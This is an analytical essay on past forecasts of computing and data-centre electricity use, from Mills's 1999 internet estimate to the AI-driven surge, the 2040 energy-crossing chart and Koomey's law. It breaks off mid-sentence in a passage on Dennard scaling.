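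The table below separates the two errors for all digital equipment. It assumes that the actual share stayed at 3.2%, while the forecast share rose from 13% in 1999 to 50% in 2009 and kept rising at the same rate.

| Year | Forecast share | Times too high from level | Times too high from growth | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 13% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 2004 | 25% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2009 | 50% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
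| 2014 | 98% | 4.1 | 7.5 | 31 |

By 2009, the errors in the starting level and the growth rate are nearly equal. If Huber and Mills had started from 3.2% and kept their growth rate, they would have forecast 12%. If they had started from 13% and assumed a constant share, they would have forecast 13%. The errors multiply, so their logarithms add, and on a logarithmic scale the starting level accounts for 51% of the total error and growth for 49%. After 2010 the growth error would have been larger, and by 2015 the forecast would have implied that computers used more electricity than the whole country.

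How much of the forecast's error came from the level depends on how the share actually changed. Koomey (2010), in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*, put all computers at about 3% of US electricity in 2000 and "a few percent" in 2010. If the share had risen to 5%, the forecast would have been ten times too high, and the level would account for 61% of the error.

The forecast's starting level for the internet alone was eight times too high. No one measured how fast the internet's consumption then grew, but data centres provide a rough comparison. Their US consumption rose 90% from 2000 to 2005 and 24% from 2005 to 2010, or about 2.4-fold over the decade, according to Berkeley Lab (2016). For the forecast to be right, consumption had to grow roughly fivefold. If internet equipment's consumption grew as fast as that of data centres, the starting level accounts for almost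 three-quarters of the forecast's error.

In 1999, anyone with a power meter could have found much of the error in the estimate of current electricity use. The error in the growth forecast was harder to prove at the time, and the Berkeley memo did not address future growth. Lovins thought the growth claim was more important. He objected that Mills had not weighed the rising number of devices against the falling energy use of each. Mills answered that growth in the number of devices would greatly outweigh any gains in efficiency.

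### Later defences of Mills

Marlo Lewis, who had been staff director of the subcommittee that heard Mills, argued in MasterResource's *Mark Mills* (2009) that events had proved Mills right. Lewis cited an IEA projection that the energy used by computers and consumer electronics would double by 2022 and triple by 2030. He declined to settle the dispute over the 8%.

The IEA projection supports Mills's claim that demand would rise, but not his claims about how much or how fast. The projection included televisions and mobile phones, and doubling by 2022 means growth of about 5.5% a year, less than a third of the rate the Forbes forecast required.

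Mills later wrote a sequel, *The Cloud Begins With Coal* (2013), sponsored by the National Mining Association and a coal-power group. In testimony to Congress, Mills (2025) argued that data centres' demand for power has risen because computing has become more efficient, a version of the Jevons paradox. Even if that is true of recent growth, it does not make the 1999 starting figure more accurate. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, retold the episode as a warning against building too many power plants for AI.

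### The outcome in 2010

Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to Koomey's *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*. Computerworld reported the range as 1.7% to 2.2%.

This 2% is not directly comparable with the 8% for 1998 or the 50% forecast. Mills's estimate included home and office PCs, telephone exchanges and the manufacture of computers, none of which count as data centres, but data centres also do work unrelated to the internet, such as running company payrolls.

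Mills estimated that mainframes and web servers, the closest match in his table to data centres, used 124 TWh in 1998. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that all US data centres used about 67 TWh in 2010, little more than half as much.

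## Data centres from 2000 to 2025: a doubling, a plateau and a new surge

US data centres used almost twice as much electricity in 2005 as in 2000. Growth then slowed and nearly stopped after 2010. It picked up again from 2017, and consumption is now rising faster than it did in the early 2000s. In each period, forecasters mostly expected the recent pattern to continue.

Three reports from Berkeley Lab together cover 2000 to 2025. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated consumption from 2000 to 2014. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covered 2014 to 2023. An update with the same title as the first report (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) added 2024 and 2025.

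| Years | Growth over the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | nearly 90% | 14% |
| 2005–2010 | 24% | 4% |
| 2010–2014 | 4% | 1% |
| 2014–2016 | almost none | almost none |
| 2016–2018 | about 27% | 13% |
| 2018–2023 | about 130% | 18% |
| 2023–2024 | 14% | 14% |
| 2024–2025 | 22% | 22% |

The last row is partly a projection, because the researchers had equipment shipments for only the first three quarters of 2025.

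An analyst in 2005 who extended the growth of the previous five years would have forecast that data centres would use about 550 TWh in 2023. They actually used about 176 TWh. An analyst in 2014 who extended the growth since 2010 would have forecast about 77 TWh, less than half the actual figure.

### The 2007 forecast of another doubling

In December 2006, Congress asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to study the energy use of data centres, and the agency gave the work to a team led by Berkeley Lab. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006. This was 1.5% of US electricity use and more than double the amount in 2000.

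They made a bottom-up estimate, as Mills had in 1999, but worked out the number of servers, disk drives and network ports in use from shipments and replacement rates. They then roughly doubled their estimate of the equipment's energy use to allow for cooling and power losses.

The team made two baseline projections for 2011. One extended the growth in energy use from 2000 to 2006. The other allowed for efficiency improvements that companies were already making, but still had consumption growing by at least 10% a year and nearly doubling to more than 100 TWh. Peak demand would rise from 7 to 12 GW, an increase the team equated to ten more power plants.

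They also estimated that further efficiency measures could save 23 to 74 TWh in 2011. If most operators copied the best existing data centres, consumption would fall below its 2006 level. The team looked only five years ahead because shipment forecasts went no further and they doubted anyone could reasonably forecast such a fast-changing industry beyond that.

*Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011) found that consumption rose by about 36% in the United States and by 56% worldwide over those five years. Berkeley Lab later estimated US growth at only 24%, and its figures imply that US data centres used about 68 TWh in 2011. The forecast was therefore at least 45% too high. Its starting figure was close to later estimates, so most of the error came from overestimating growth.

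### Why the second doubling did not happen

Koomey, who had worked on the 2007 report, tested which of its assumptions had failed. Under the old forecast of server numbers and trend in electricity per server, US consumption would have grown by 93% from 2005 to 2010. Updating the server numbers and slightly lowering the allowance for cooling cut that growth to 53%. Assuming as well that electricity per server had stopped rising, and lowering the cooling allowance again, cut it to 20%. His estimate of actual growth, 36%, is about midway between the last two results. On a logarithmic scale, the first change, to server numbers and cooling, accounts for about two-thirds of the forecast's error.

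The number of volume servers, the cheapest and most common type, doubled between 2000 and 2005. Over the next five years it grew by only about 20% in the United States. The 2008 financial crisis reduced purchases, and companies adopted virtualisation, software that lets one physical server do the work of several.

Koomey's range overlapped with the EPA report's "improved operation" scenario, in which operators ran their existing equipment more efficiently. But he attributed the lower consumption mainly to companies having fewer servers than expected, and only partly to those efficiency measures. A reader who compared only the totals might have concluded that operators had followed the EPA's advice.

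### Andrae and Edler's forecast for 2030

By 2015 data centres' electricity use had almost stopped growing in the United States, but Andrae and Edler (2015), two researchers at the telecoms company Huawei, expected rapid growth worldwide. For their forecast in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, they multiplied data centres' consumption in 2010 by the expected growth in internet traffic, then reduced the result to allow for a yearly fall in the energy needed per unit of traffic.

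The network equipment maker Cisco had forecast traffic within and between data centres up to 2018. Andrae and Edler extended Cisco's growth rate of 23% a year to 2030 and added the traffic between data centres and users. In their expected scenario, the total rises from 1,400 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) in 2010 to 107,000 in 2030, a 76-fold increase, or about 24% a year.

| Scenario | Best | Expected | Worst |
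|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in 2030, exabytes | 80,000 | 107,000 | 156,000 |
| Yearly fall in energy per exabyte, to 2021 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly fall from 2022 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Data centres' use in 2030, TWh | 1,137 | 2,967 | 7,933 |
| As a multiple of 2010 | 6 | 15 | 40 |

The expected figure can be checked by hand. Data centres used 0.14 TWh per exabyte in 2010, or 196 TWh in total. Eleven years of 10% reductions and nine years of 5% reductions give

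196 × 76.4 × 0.90¹¹ × 0.95⁹ ≈ 2,960 TWh

which matches the published 2,967 TWh apart from rounding.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency gains would slow after 2021. With traffic growing steadily at 24% a year, consumption would grow by 12% a year if energy per exabyte fell by 10% annually, but by 18% if it fell by only 5%. If the 10% reductions had continued to 2030, the forecast would have been about 1,820 TWh. Andrae and Edler expected chip improvements to slow. According to Mytton and Ashtine's *Sources of data center energy estimates*, however, Andrae and Edler did not explain why they chose 5%, and their sources were online magazine articles.

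Efficiency also accounts for most of the sevenfold difference between the best and worst scenarios. The worst case has about twice as much traffic as the best, but needs about 3.6 times as much energy per exabyte in 2030.

### The 51% worst case

Andrae and Edler's best-known figure is that communication technology could use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. That is their worst case, and their expected scenario puts the share at 21%. The 51% covers data centres, phone and internet networks, computers, phones and televisions, and the electricity needed to manufacture all this equipment. Data centres made up only about a quarter of it.

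The worst-case total was 30,715 TWh, more electricity than the whole world used in 2025. Andrae and Edler called the worst case for data centres "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought that economics would probably prevent it. They expected communication technology's electricity use to be around the average of the best and expected scenarios. They also admitted that their method for estimating manufacturing electricity was imprecise. For networks and data centres, they assumed it was proportional to the electricity used in operation, so any overestimate of operation inflated the manufacturing estimate too.

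Andrae lowered the forecast in later papers. Two of the three scenarios published in 2015 had data centres using more than 2,000 TWh in 2030. Mytton and Ashtine list only one estimate that high in each of two papers Andrae published in 2019 and 2020. One of the 2019 versions changed the assumptions about traffic and efficiency without explaining the new values. Andrae also tried a different method, multiplying the energy used per processor instruction by the estimated number of instructions the world's processors would carry out.

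The Shift Project, a French think tank, used the 2015 forecast's method in 2019, and many news organisations reported the result. Mytton noted in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* that the 2015 paper had nearly 600 citations, and blamed it and its successors for most of the extreme figures in circulation.

### A bottom-up estimate finds a plateau

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues challenged forecasts based on demand for data centres' services. They estimated from the bottom up that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. They released their spreadsheet model so others could check and change the assumptions.

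Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2010 was almost the same as Andrae and Edler's 196 TWh, so the two groups disagreed about growth after that year. If traffic had grown steadily from 2010 to 2030, Andrae and Edler's expected scenario would have reached about 480 TWh in 2018, more than twice Masanet and colleagues' estimate.

According to Mytton and Ashtine, over about a decade network traffic rose elevenfold, storage capacity 26-fold and the number of server instances (virtual servers, many of which can run on one physical machine) more than sevenfold. If electricity use rose only slightly over the same decade, energy per unit of traffic must have fallen by about 20% a year, faster than the 15% assumed in Andrae and Edler's best case.

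More recent events also suggest that traffic is a poor guide to energy use. Internet traffic jumped in 2020 when many people started working from home, but telecoms operators such as Telefónica reported no matching rise in their networks' energy use. This is better evidence about short-term changes than long-term ones, because operators can handle a sudden increase with spare capacity but may need to buy equipment if the increase lasts.

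### How data centres did more work with little extra electricity

Much of the saving came from using fewer, busier servers. An idle server can draw a large part of its maximum power. Shehabi and colleagues estimate a conventional server's average power as

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

where utilisation is the average share of its capacity in use.

Suppose that a server draws 200 watts when idle and 400 watts at full load. Ten such servers, each 10% busy, draw 220 watts each, or 2,200 watts in total. Two servers that are 50% busy can do the same work with 600 watts. If the ten servers are in a small server room with a power usage effectiveness of 2.0, the total rises to 4,400 watts. The two busier servers in a large facility with a ratio of 1.2 need 720 watts, which is 84% less, without any improvement in the chips.

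But the operator cannot repeat this saving. A single server at full load, in a building that used no electricity for cooling or other overheads, would still draw 400 watts. The first move saved 3,680 watts, and further moves of the same kind could save at most another 320.

The US figures fit this pattern. Server shipments grew by 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, 5% a year from 2005 to 2010, and 3% a year after that. Nearly all the growth after 2010 went to hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities run by companies such as Google and Amazon, which kept their servers busier. Power per server had stopped rising around 2005, and newer servers used less power when idle. Each disk drive stored more data, and network ports needed less power.

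To estimate how much this mattered, Shehabi and colleagues calculated how much electricity data centres would have used if chips had kept improving but other efficiency measures had stayed at their 2010 levels. They held constant the utilisation of servers, their idle power, the power of disk drives and network ports, and the overhead for cooling. Data centres would then have needed about 620 TWh more between 2010 and 2020. That averages 62 TWh a year, nearly as much as the industry actually used each year. However, the figures for 2015 to 2020 were projections, so the total includes savings that were only expected.

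### A rival estimate twice as high

Not everyone agreed that consumption had levelled off worldwide. Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute, a German research organisation, estimated that data centres used 400 TWh in 2020, compared with 196 TWh in the estimate by Masanet and colleagues. Both figures came from detailed bottom-up models, and Mytton considered them the only two credible estimates of global consumption.

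One reason for the difference was that Hintemann included cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform huge numbers of calculations to earn digital currency. In July 2022, two public trackers put Bitcoin's consumption at 81 and 132 TWh a year. Bitcoin accounted for about two-thirds of all cryptocurrency demand, so all mining would have used roughly 120 to 200 TWh. These figures are for two years later, but they show that including mining can add a lot to the total.

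The two models also differed in their estimates of how much work had moved from companies' own server rooms to large cloud, or "hyperscale", data centres. About half of all hyperscale centres were in the United States, and some researchers suggested that other countries had benefited less from these centres' efficiency.

A survey-based study for the European Union suggests that the global estimate of 196 TWh was too low. In 2017 it projected that data centres in EU countries alone would use 104 TWh in 2020. Berkeley Lab's figure for the United States was 76 TWh in 2018. Together these make 180 TWh, leaving only 16 TWh for China, Japan and everywhere else, so either the EU projection was far too high or the global estimate was too low. The IEA's later figures imply about 270 TWh in 2020, between the two rival estimates.

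Metered electricity use by data centres in Ireland rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020, or about 20% a year. Ireland attracts many hyperscale facilities, so part of this growth may have replaced less efficient computing elsewhere. The Irish figures are therefore compatible with a global plateau, but a planner who applied the global growth rate to Ireland's grid would have greatly underestimated demand from data centres.

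### How good the estimates are

Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications published between 2007 and 2021. Even after they excluded five estimates above 2,000 TWh, the highest global figures for 2010, 2020 and 2030 were about ten times the lowest. The estimates varied more the further they extended into the future. Extrapolations usually started from the same figures as bottom-up estimates but soon diverged.

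The reviewers also traced 676 uses of sources in these publications. Only 31% were peer-reviewed. About 11% had broken links, and another 10% were cited too vaguely to find. Private market data were a particular problem because outsiders often could not check them. The research company IDC, which tracks server shipments, supplied data for 43% of the publications, and Cisco for 30%.

Estimates that look independent can therefore share the same errors. For example, three often-cited studies all used IDC data directly, and two also used it indirectly by citing one of the others. If IDC had undercounted servers, all three estimates could have been too low, and their agreement would have wrongly seemed to confirm them.

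Shipment data can also miss machines that companies have forgotten. Koomey cited anecdotal reports that 10–30% of servers in many data centres were drawing power without doing useful work. Market researchers probably assumed that companies had retired these machines.

### The forecast that US consumption would stay flat

The 2016 Berkeley Lab report estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected that they would use 73 TWh in 2020, an increase of 4% in six years. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that server shipments would keep growing by 3% a year and that efficiency would keep improving. They expected the number of servers to rise by 40% between 2010 and 2020, with little effect on electricity use.

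They also projected consumption if operators became more efficient than current trends suggested. In the most efficient case, consumption in 2020 would be 33 TWh lower than in the main projection. Every projection was flat or falling except the one that held efficiency at its 2010 level, which they did not present as a forecast. None of these projections covered faster growth in demand.

Data centres used about 76 TWh in 2018, already more than the projection for 2020, and 176 TWh in 2023. Extending the projection's slow growth to 2023 gives about 75 TWh, less than half the actual figure.

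The comparison understates the error in the growth forecast because the researchers later lowered their estimate for 2014 from 70 TWh to 58 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2025). From this lower starting point, consumption grew by 31% in four years, compared with the 4% forecast for six years in the earlier report.

Several changes contributed to the lower figure for 2014. Updated data showed slightly fewer servers, and more of them were in small data centres, where they were less busy and so drew less power. Shehabi and colleagues also found a mistake in how the earlier report treated the largest servers. Although its estimate was bottom-up, the report had extrapolated these servers' power use exponentially, extending an old trend by a fixed percentage each year for many years. The resulting wattages were higher than those of any such servers that manufacturers later shipped.

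### What ended the plateau

Shehabi and colleagues wrote that the 2016 projections had missed the rise of AI. AI servers contain accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). GPU servers for AI used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. But the consumption of conventional servers doubled over the same period.

| Approximate US consumption, TWh | 2014 | 2023 |
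|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 30 | nearly 60 |
| AI servers with GPUs | under 2 | over 40 |
| Data storage | 7 | 16 |
| Networking | 2 | 5 |
| Cooling and power losses | 23 | 53 |
| Total | 58 | 176 |

Without the AI servers and their cooling, data centres would still have used about 120 to 130 TWh in 2023, at least 60% more than an extension of the 2016 projection. AI made the surge much larger, but the plateau would probably have ended anyway.

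One reason is that companies had already moved most of their computing to more efficient sites. In 2014, their internal data centres accounted for over 60% of the electricity used by servers. By 2023 the share was close to 10%. Moving the rest could save some electricity, but much less than the earlier moves did.

The savings in cooling were also limited. The average power usage effectiveness of US data centres fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023. For a fixed amount of computing equipment, this cut total electricity use by about 12%, or 1.5% a year, while consumption grew by 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Facilities for AI equipment already had a power usage effectiveness of 1.145 in 2024, according to Smith and colleagues, so eliminating all of their overhead would save less than 13% of their electricity.

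Meanwhile operators began adding servers much faster. During the plateau, they had met much of the new demand by using their existing capacity better, but between 2018 and 2024 the number of servers rose from 16.3 million to 30.9 million. Of the 2024 total, 4.2 million had accelerators. The number without accelerators grew by nearly 9% a year.

### Why AI servers added so much

AI servers draw far more power than conventional ones. The figures above imply that a conventional server averaged roughly 250 watts, while a server with custom AI chips, such as those designed by Google or Amazon, averaged 950 watts in 2024. Newer AI chips performed more calculations per unit of energy, but Smith and colleagues found that the amount of computation grew even faster.

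Operators also use many AI servers intensively. Berkeley Lab assumes that servers training AI models are about 80% utilised, compared with 10–20% for conventional servers in companies' own data centres. Moving work onto fewer, busier machines saved a great deal of energy in the 2010s, but it can save little when machines are already busy.

Operators need enough servers to answer users' requests at the busiest times, so many stand idle at other times. In 2024, Shehabi and colleagues assumed that these servers were 40% utilised. After industry experts said this was too high, Smith and colleagues used figures that rise to only 20% by 2030.

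The change matters because an AI server uses much less power when idle. If a server draws 7 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle, it averages 4 kilowatts at 40% utilisation and 3 at 20%, a quarter less. The researchers lowered their estimates for past years partly for this reason and partly because updated data showed fewer GPU shipments. They put consumption at 192 TWh in 2024, 14% more than in 2023, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, down from their earlier estimate of 176.

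The revision does not change the overall trend. Smith and colleagues found that estimates from several organisations broadly agreed on growth from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to 150–200 TWh in 2023. Some of these organisations may have used the same shipment data, but a shared error would have to be very large for consumption to have stayed flat. The revision shows that researchers can still be unsure about utilisation after a year has ended, and that a reasonable change in the assumed level can alter the result by several terawatt-hours.

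### What the plateau researchers had warned about

The researchers who documented the plateau did not claim it would last indefinitely. The 2016 report's projection of little growth covered only the rest of the decade. In 2020, Masanet and colleagues listed AI first among the technologies likely to increase demand for data centres, ahead of self-driving vehicles and connected energy systems. They objected to forecasts that ignored efficiency, but described the remaining potential for savings as "near-term".

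Mytton summarised a guide by two leading researchers in the field, who warned that projections more than a few years ahead were probably highly inaccurate. Their warning applied to forecasts of flat consumption as much as to forecasts of rapid growth. They also advised checking the age of the data, since efficiency can change quickly.

However, Masanet and colleagues did not predict the surge that followed. Assuming that current trends would continue, they expected the world's data centres to use 210 TWh in 2023, only 2% more than in 2018. The IEA later estimated about 360 TWh, which was 72% higher. Some of this gap existed from the start, because the IEA's figure for 2020 was already about 38% higher than theirs, but they had also underestimated growth.

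## The forecast that computing would outgrow the world's energy supply by 2040

*Rebooting the IT Revolution*, published in September 2015, warned that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produced. The report came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip makers, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit consortium that manages university research for its member companies. Its chart showed computing's energy use rising along a steep exponential curve and meeting a slowly rising line for world energy production around 2040. At the time, data centres' electricity use was growing by only a few per cent a year.

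### How the 2015 chart worked

The calculation started with the number of instructions (basic steps such as adding two numbers) that all the world's computers could carry out per second. The researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López had estimated that the capacity of general-purpose computers grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007. The two industry groups extended Hilbert and López's figures to 2040 and got about 5 × 10¹⁹ MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

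They then estimated how many binary transitions these instructions would need. A binary transition is one switch of a bit between 0 and 1. Data on 39 processors made between 1971 and 2011 fitted the formula

transitions per second = 3 × 10¹⁰ × MIPS^1.56

so a processor that was twice as fast made almost three times as many transitions. Finally, they multiplied the transitions by the energy each one used, about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a whole system, including its memory and connections. At that rate, computing's energy use would exceed world energy production by 2040.

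In the forecast, the energy per transition stayed at 10⁻¹⁴ joules for the whole period. Because faster processors make more transitions for each instruction, a tenfold increase in a processor's speed would have multiplied its energy per instruction by 3.6. Actual energy per instruction had been falling for decades because engineers kept reducing the energy of each transition.

### Problems with the inputs

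The formula covered only general-purpose processors. The groups expected special-purpose chips, including graphics processors, to provide about 10,000 times as much capacity by 2040, but they knew of no established link between those chips' instructions and transitions. They doubled the general-purpose total to account at least partly for the special-purpose chips.

When SRC and the association presented a later version of the chart, someone asked whether specialised processors would change the trend. In the written answers, *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), the speakers agreed they would, because a GPU uses less energy than a general-purpose processor for the same performance. GPUs now do most AI computing, so the formula is a poor fit for AI, today's fastest-growing kind of computing.

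The formula also describes single processors, so the result depends on how many processors share the work. One processor that became 10,000 times faster would make 1.7 million times as many transitions, while 10,000 processors of the old speed would together make only 10,000 times as many.

The energy figure also looks too high. By the formula, a processor running at 100,000 MIPS makes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ transitions a second, and at 10⁻¹⁴ joules each it would draw 19 kilowatts. In *New compute trajectories for energy efficiency* (2021), SRC's chief scientist, Victor Zhirnov, put processors at about 1,000 MIPS per watt, so one running at that speed would draw about 100 watts. Memory and other components add to that, but hardly enough to explain a nearly 200-fold difference.

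### New numbers, same date

In 2020 the two groups published a second version of the chart in their *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. They put the energy per transition inside a processor at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a thousandth of the earlier figure for a whole system. The chart's main line allowed for further improvements in chips, but still showed computing's energy use doubling about every three years, or growing 26% a year. Zhirnov again predicted that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produced.

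The second chart kept the same date because it had far more transitions, each using far less energy, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The world's primary energy supply was roughly 600 exajoules, or about 167,000 TWh, in 2018. With 2% annual growth, it would reach about 930 exajoules in 2040. It would take 9 × 10³⁴ transitions, at 10⁻¹⁴ joules each, to use all of it. According to Zhirnov's slides, the world's computers had already made about 10³⁵ transitions in 2018.

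Zhirnov's slides also give two different starting levels for computing's energy use. One slide puts it at about 10¹⁸ joules, or 278 TWh, in 2018. Another gives the current energy per transition as 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which for 10³⁵ transitions comes to 10¹⁹ joules, or about 2,800 TWh. All these figures are rounded to the nearest power of ten, so rounding may explain some of the difference.

| Energy use in 2018 | Growth per year | Year it passes world energy supply |
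|---|---|---|
| 2,800 TWh | 26% | 2037 |
| 278 TWh | 26% | 2048 |
| 278 TWh | 17% | 2065 |
| 278 TWh | 10% | 2103 |

The table assumes that world energy supply grows 2% a year. At 26% a year, computing's energy use grows tenfold in about a decade, so a tenfold change in the starting level moves the crossing by only 11 years. The growth rate matters far more. The 10% and 17% rows use the IEA's growth rates for data centres in 2015–2024 and in 2025. Data centres are only part of computing, but if all computing grew at either rate, the crossing would come decades after 2040.

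The groups compared their main line with eight outside studies, including both Masanet and colleagues' plateau and Andrae and Edler's forecast of rapid growth. On a logarithmic chart covering many powers of ten, studies that disagree by a factor of two can all appear close to the same line.

### Is 2% a year linear?

The groups wrote that world energy production was growing "only linearly, by approximately 2% a year", but growth of 2% a year is exponential and doubles production in 35 years. Linear growth from 600 exajoules would add a fixed 12 exajoules a year, which is 2% at first but only 1.4% by 2040.

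The mistake makes little difference to the forecast date. If computing's energy use starts at 2,800 TWh in 2018, it would pass a linearly growing energy supply about three months earlier than an exponentially growing one. Even if energy supply stopped growing, the crossing would come less than two years sooner. The differences are small because computing's energy use doubles every three years, far faster than supply grows in either case. But the wording wrongly suggests that computing's energy use and energy supply follow different kinds of growth, when both grow exponentially in the model, at very different rates.

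### The claim of 20% by 2030

In 2022 the US Department of Energy launched Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), a programme to make chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient in twenty years. In its media kit, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades* (2024), the department wrote that semiconductors' energy use had doubled every three years since 2010 and could reach "nearly 20% of planetary energy production" by 2030. In slides from April, the programme's leader, Tina Kaarsberg (2024), attributed a figure of nearly 25% to SRC.

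The amount of electricity the forecast implies depends on whether "energy production" means primary energy or only electricity. A typical fuel-burning power station turns perhaps 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity.

| Meaning of "20% of energy production" | TWh | Share of world electricity use in 2025 | Multiple of data centres' use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy, counted directly | 33,000 | 117% | 69 |
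| Primary energy, converted to electricity at 40% | 13,000 | 47% | 27 |
| Electricity only | 5,700 | 20% | 12 |

The first two rows use the 2018 energy supply. A larger supply in 2030 would make the claim even more extreme.

On the most literal reading of the forecast, chips would need more electricity in 2030 than the whole world used in 2025. Even the electricity-only figure is six times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Devices outside data centres, such as phones, home computers, televisions, cars and telecoms networks, also contain chips, but for that figure to be right, they would together have to use about five times as much electricity as data centres.

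The claim about past growth also fits the measurements poorly. Doubling every three years from 2010 to 2025 would be a 32-fold increase, but data centres' consumption grew about two and a half times over that period.

The 20% figure probably came from the higher of SRC's two starting levels. If 10¹⁹ joules in 2018 doubles every three years, it reaches 160 exajoules in 2030, or 21% of an energy supply growing 2% a year. The lower level gives 2%. But 10¹⁹ joules is about 2,800 TWh, which would be nearly a tenth of the world's electricity use even in 2025. In August 2024, Kaarsberg and Shankar described computing and communication together as "just a few percent of electricity use" in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*. If that meant 4%, or about 1,100 TWh, chips' consumption would have to grow 30-fold by 2030 to reach 20% of primary energy, or 12-fold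 after allowing for losses in power stations. Doubling every three years would increase it only fourfold between 2024 and 2030.

By June 2025 the department was using a more modest forecast. Its *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025) cited Berkeley Lab for the claim that energy use could triple by 2028 in high-growth scenarios.

### A prediction or an argument for funding?

The 2015 chart supported an argument for research funding. It showed what would happen if computing kept growing and each transition kept using the same energy, and the two groups concluded that the industry needed much more efficient chips. The report was subtitled "A call to action", and the association's press release launching it, *Tech, Academic Leaders Call for Robust Research Investments* (2015), called for a large public-private research programme.

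The 2020 version made the condition clearer by including a second line, "market dynamics limited", on which energy costs stopped computing capacity from growing and the energy curve flattened. The groups asked for an extra $750 million a year for research into new ways of computing, as part of a $3.4 billion request that would have tripled federal funding for semiconductor research.

They used a similar argument for memory chips. In 2015 they estimated that the world would need to store at least 3 × 10²⁴ bits by 2040. At their figure of 1.63 × 10⁻¹² grams of silicon per bit, storing that much in flash memory would take about 5 billion kilograms of silicon, about 200 times the projected supply of wafers. This calculation also held an efficiency constant, the amount of silicon needed per bit, which manufacturers can reduce by stacking many layers of memory cells on one wafer.

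The forecast can be useful even if nobody expects it to come true. Computing cannot use more energy than the world produces, so if the growth rate was right, the chart gave the latest date by which growth had to slow. Prices would probably slow it much earlier. But the chart could not show whether better chips, higher prices or weaker demand would slow growth. Its date also depended on the assumed growth rate, and the energy use of data centres, at least, was not growing at that rate.

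The condition often disappeared when others repeated the claim. Power Magazine ran the headline *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040* and credited the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, an industry planning document that had repeated the warning. Futurism's *Demand For Power* said that the world might run out of electricity by 2040. Electricity consumption is about a sixth of primary energy supply, so at the chart's growth rate, computing would pass electricity consumption about eight years before it passed total energy production.

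Zhirnov was still showing the 2020 chart's main figures in 2023. The slides, *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors and Nanotechnology*, include a statement from Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer of the chip maker AMD, praising SRC for highlighting the issue.

### Koomey's law and its slowdown

The obvious alternative to holding efficiency constant is to extend its past rate of improvement.

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues found that calculations per kilowatt-hour had doubled roughly every year and a half for more than six decades. The trend, which became known as Koomey's law, began with the vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s, long before microchips. In MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), Koomey called it "a fundamental characteristic" of computing with electrons.

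By then the trend had already slowed. Koomey had not looked closely at the years after 2000 for the 2011 paper. He later re-analysed the same data and reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency at full output had doubled every 2.6 years since 2000, compared with every 1.6 years over the whole record. *Electrical efficiency of computing*, by AI Impacts, gives a similar figure of 2.5 years, but takes it from later work by Koomey and a co-author, so it is not independent confirmation.

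The length of the record made the slowdown harder to see. At the old rate, efficiency doubles about 40 times in 65 years. Nine years at the slower rate leave it about two doublings behind the old trend, a small gap on a chart that covers 40. But a forecaster in 2009 who started from the trend line would have put that year's efficiency at more than four times its actual value, even before projecting forward.

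The difference becomes very large over twenty years. The last column below assumes that the amount of computing grows 58% a year, the rate Hilbert and López found for capacity.

| Efficiency doubles every | Yearly gain | Gain after 20 years | Energy use after 20 years, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 54% | 5,800-fold | 1.6 |
| 2 years (the EES2 goal) | 41% | 1,024-fold | 9 |
| 2.6 years | 31% | 207-fold | 45 |

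Energy use would grow by about 2.5% a year at the old rate of chip improvement and by 21% a year at the slower rate, which is close to the 26% in the 2020 chart. A forecaster who knew only that chips were improving more slowly could therefore reasonably have expected energy use to surge in the 2000s and 2010s.

Data centres' energy use did not follow that path, partly because operators got more work out of each server. Koomey's measure covers computers running at full output, so it leaves out savings from switching off or replacing idle machines. Growth in computing also need not have stayed at 58%.

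### The end of Dennard scaling

Koomey links the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. In the 1970s the IBM engineer Robert Dennard showed that if a transistor's dimensions, voltage and current all shrink in proportion, its power use falls by the same factor as its area. Chip makers could therefore fit twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size without increasing the chip's power use.

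The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Suppose that engineers reduce every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, which halves the transistor's area. Capacitance falls to 0.7. If voltage also falls to 0.7, the switching energy falls to

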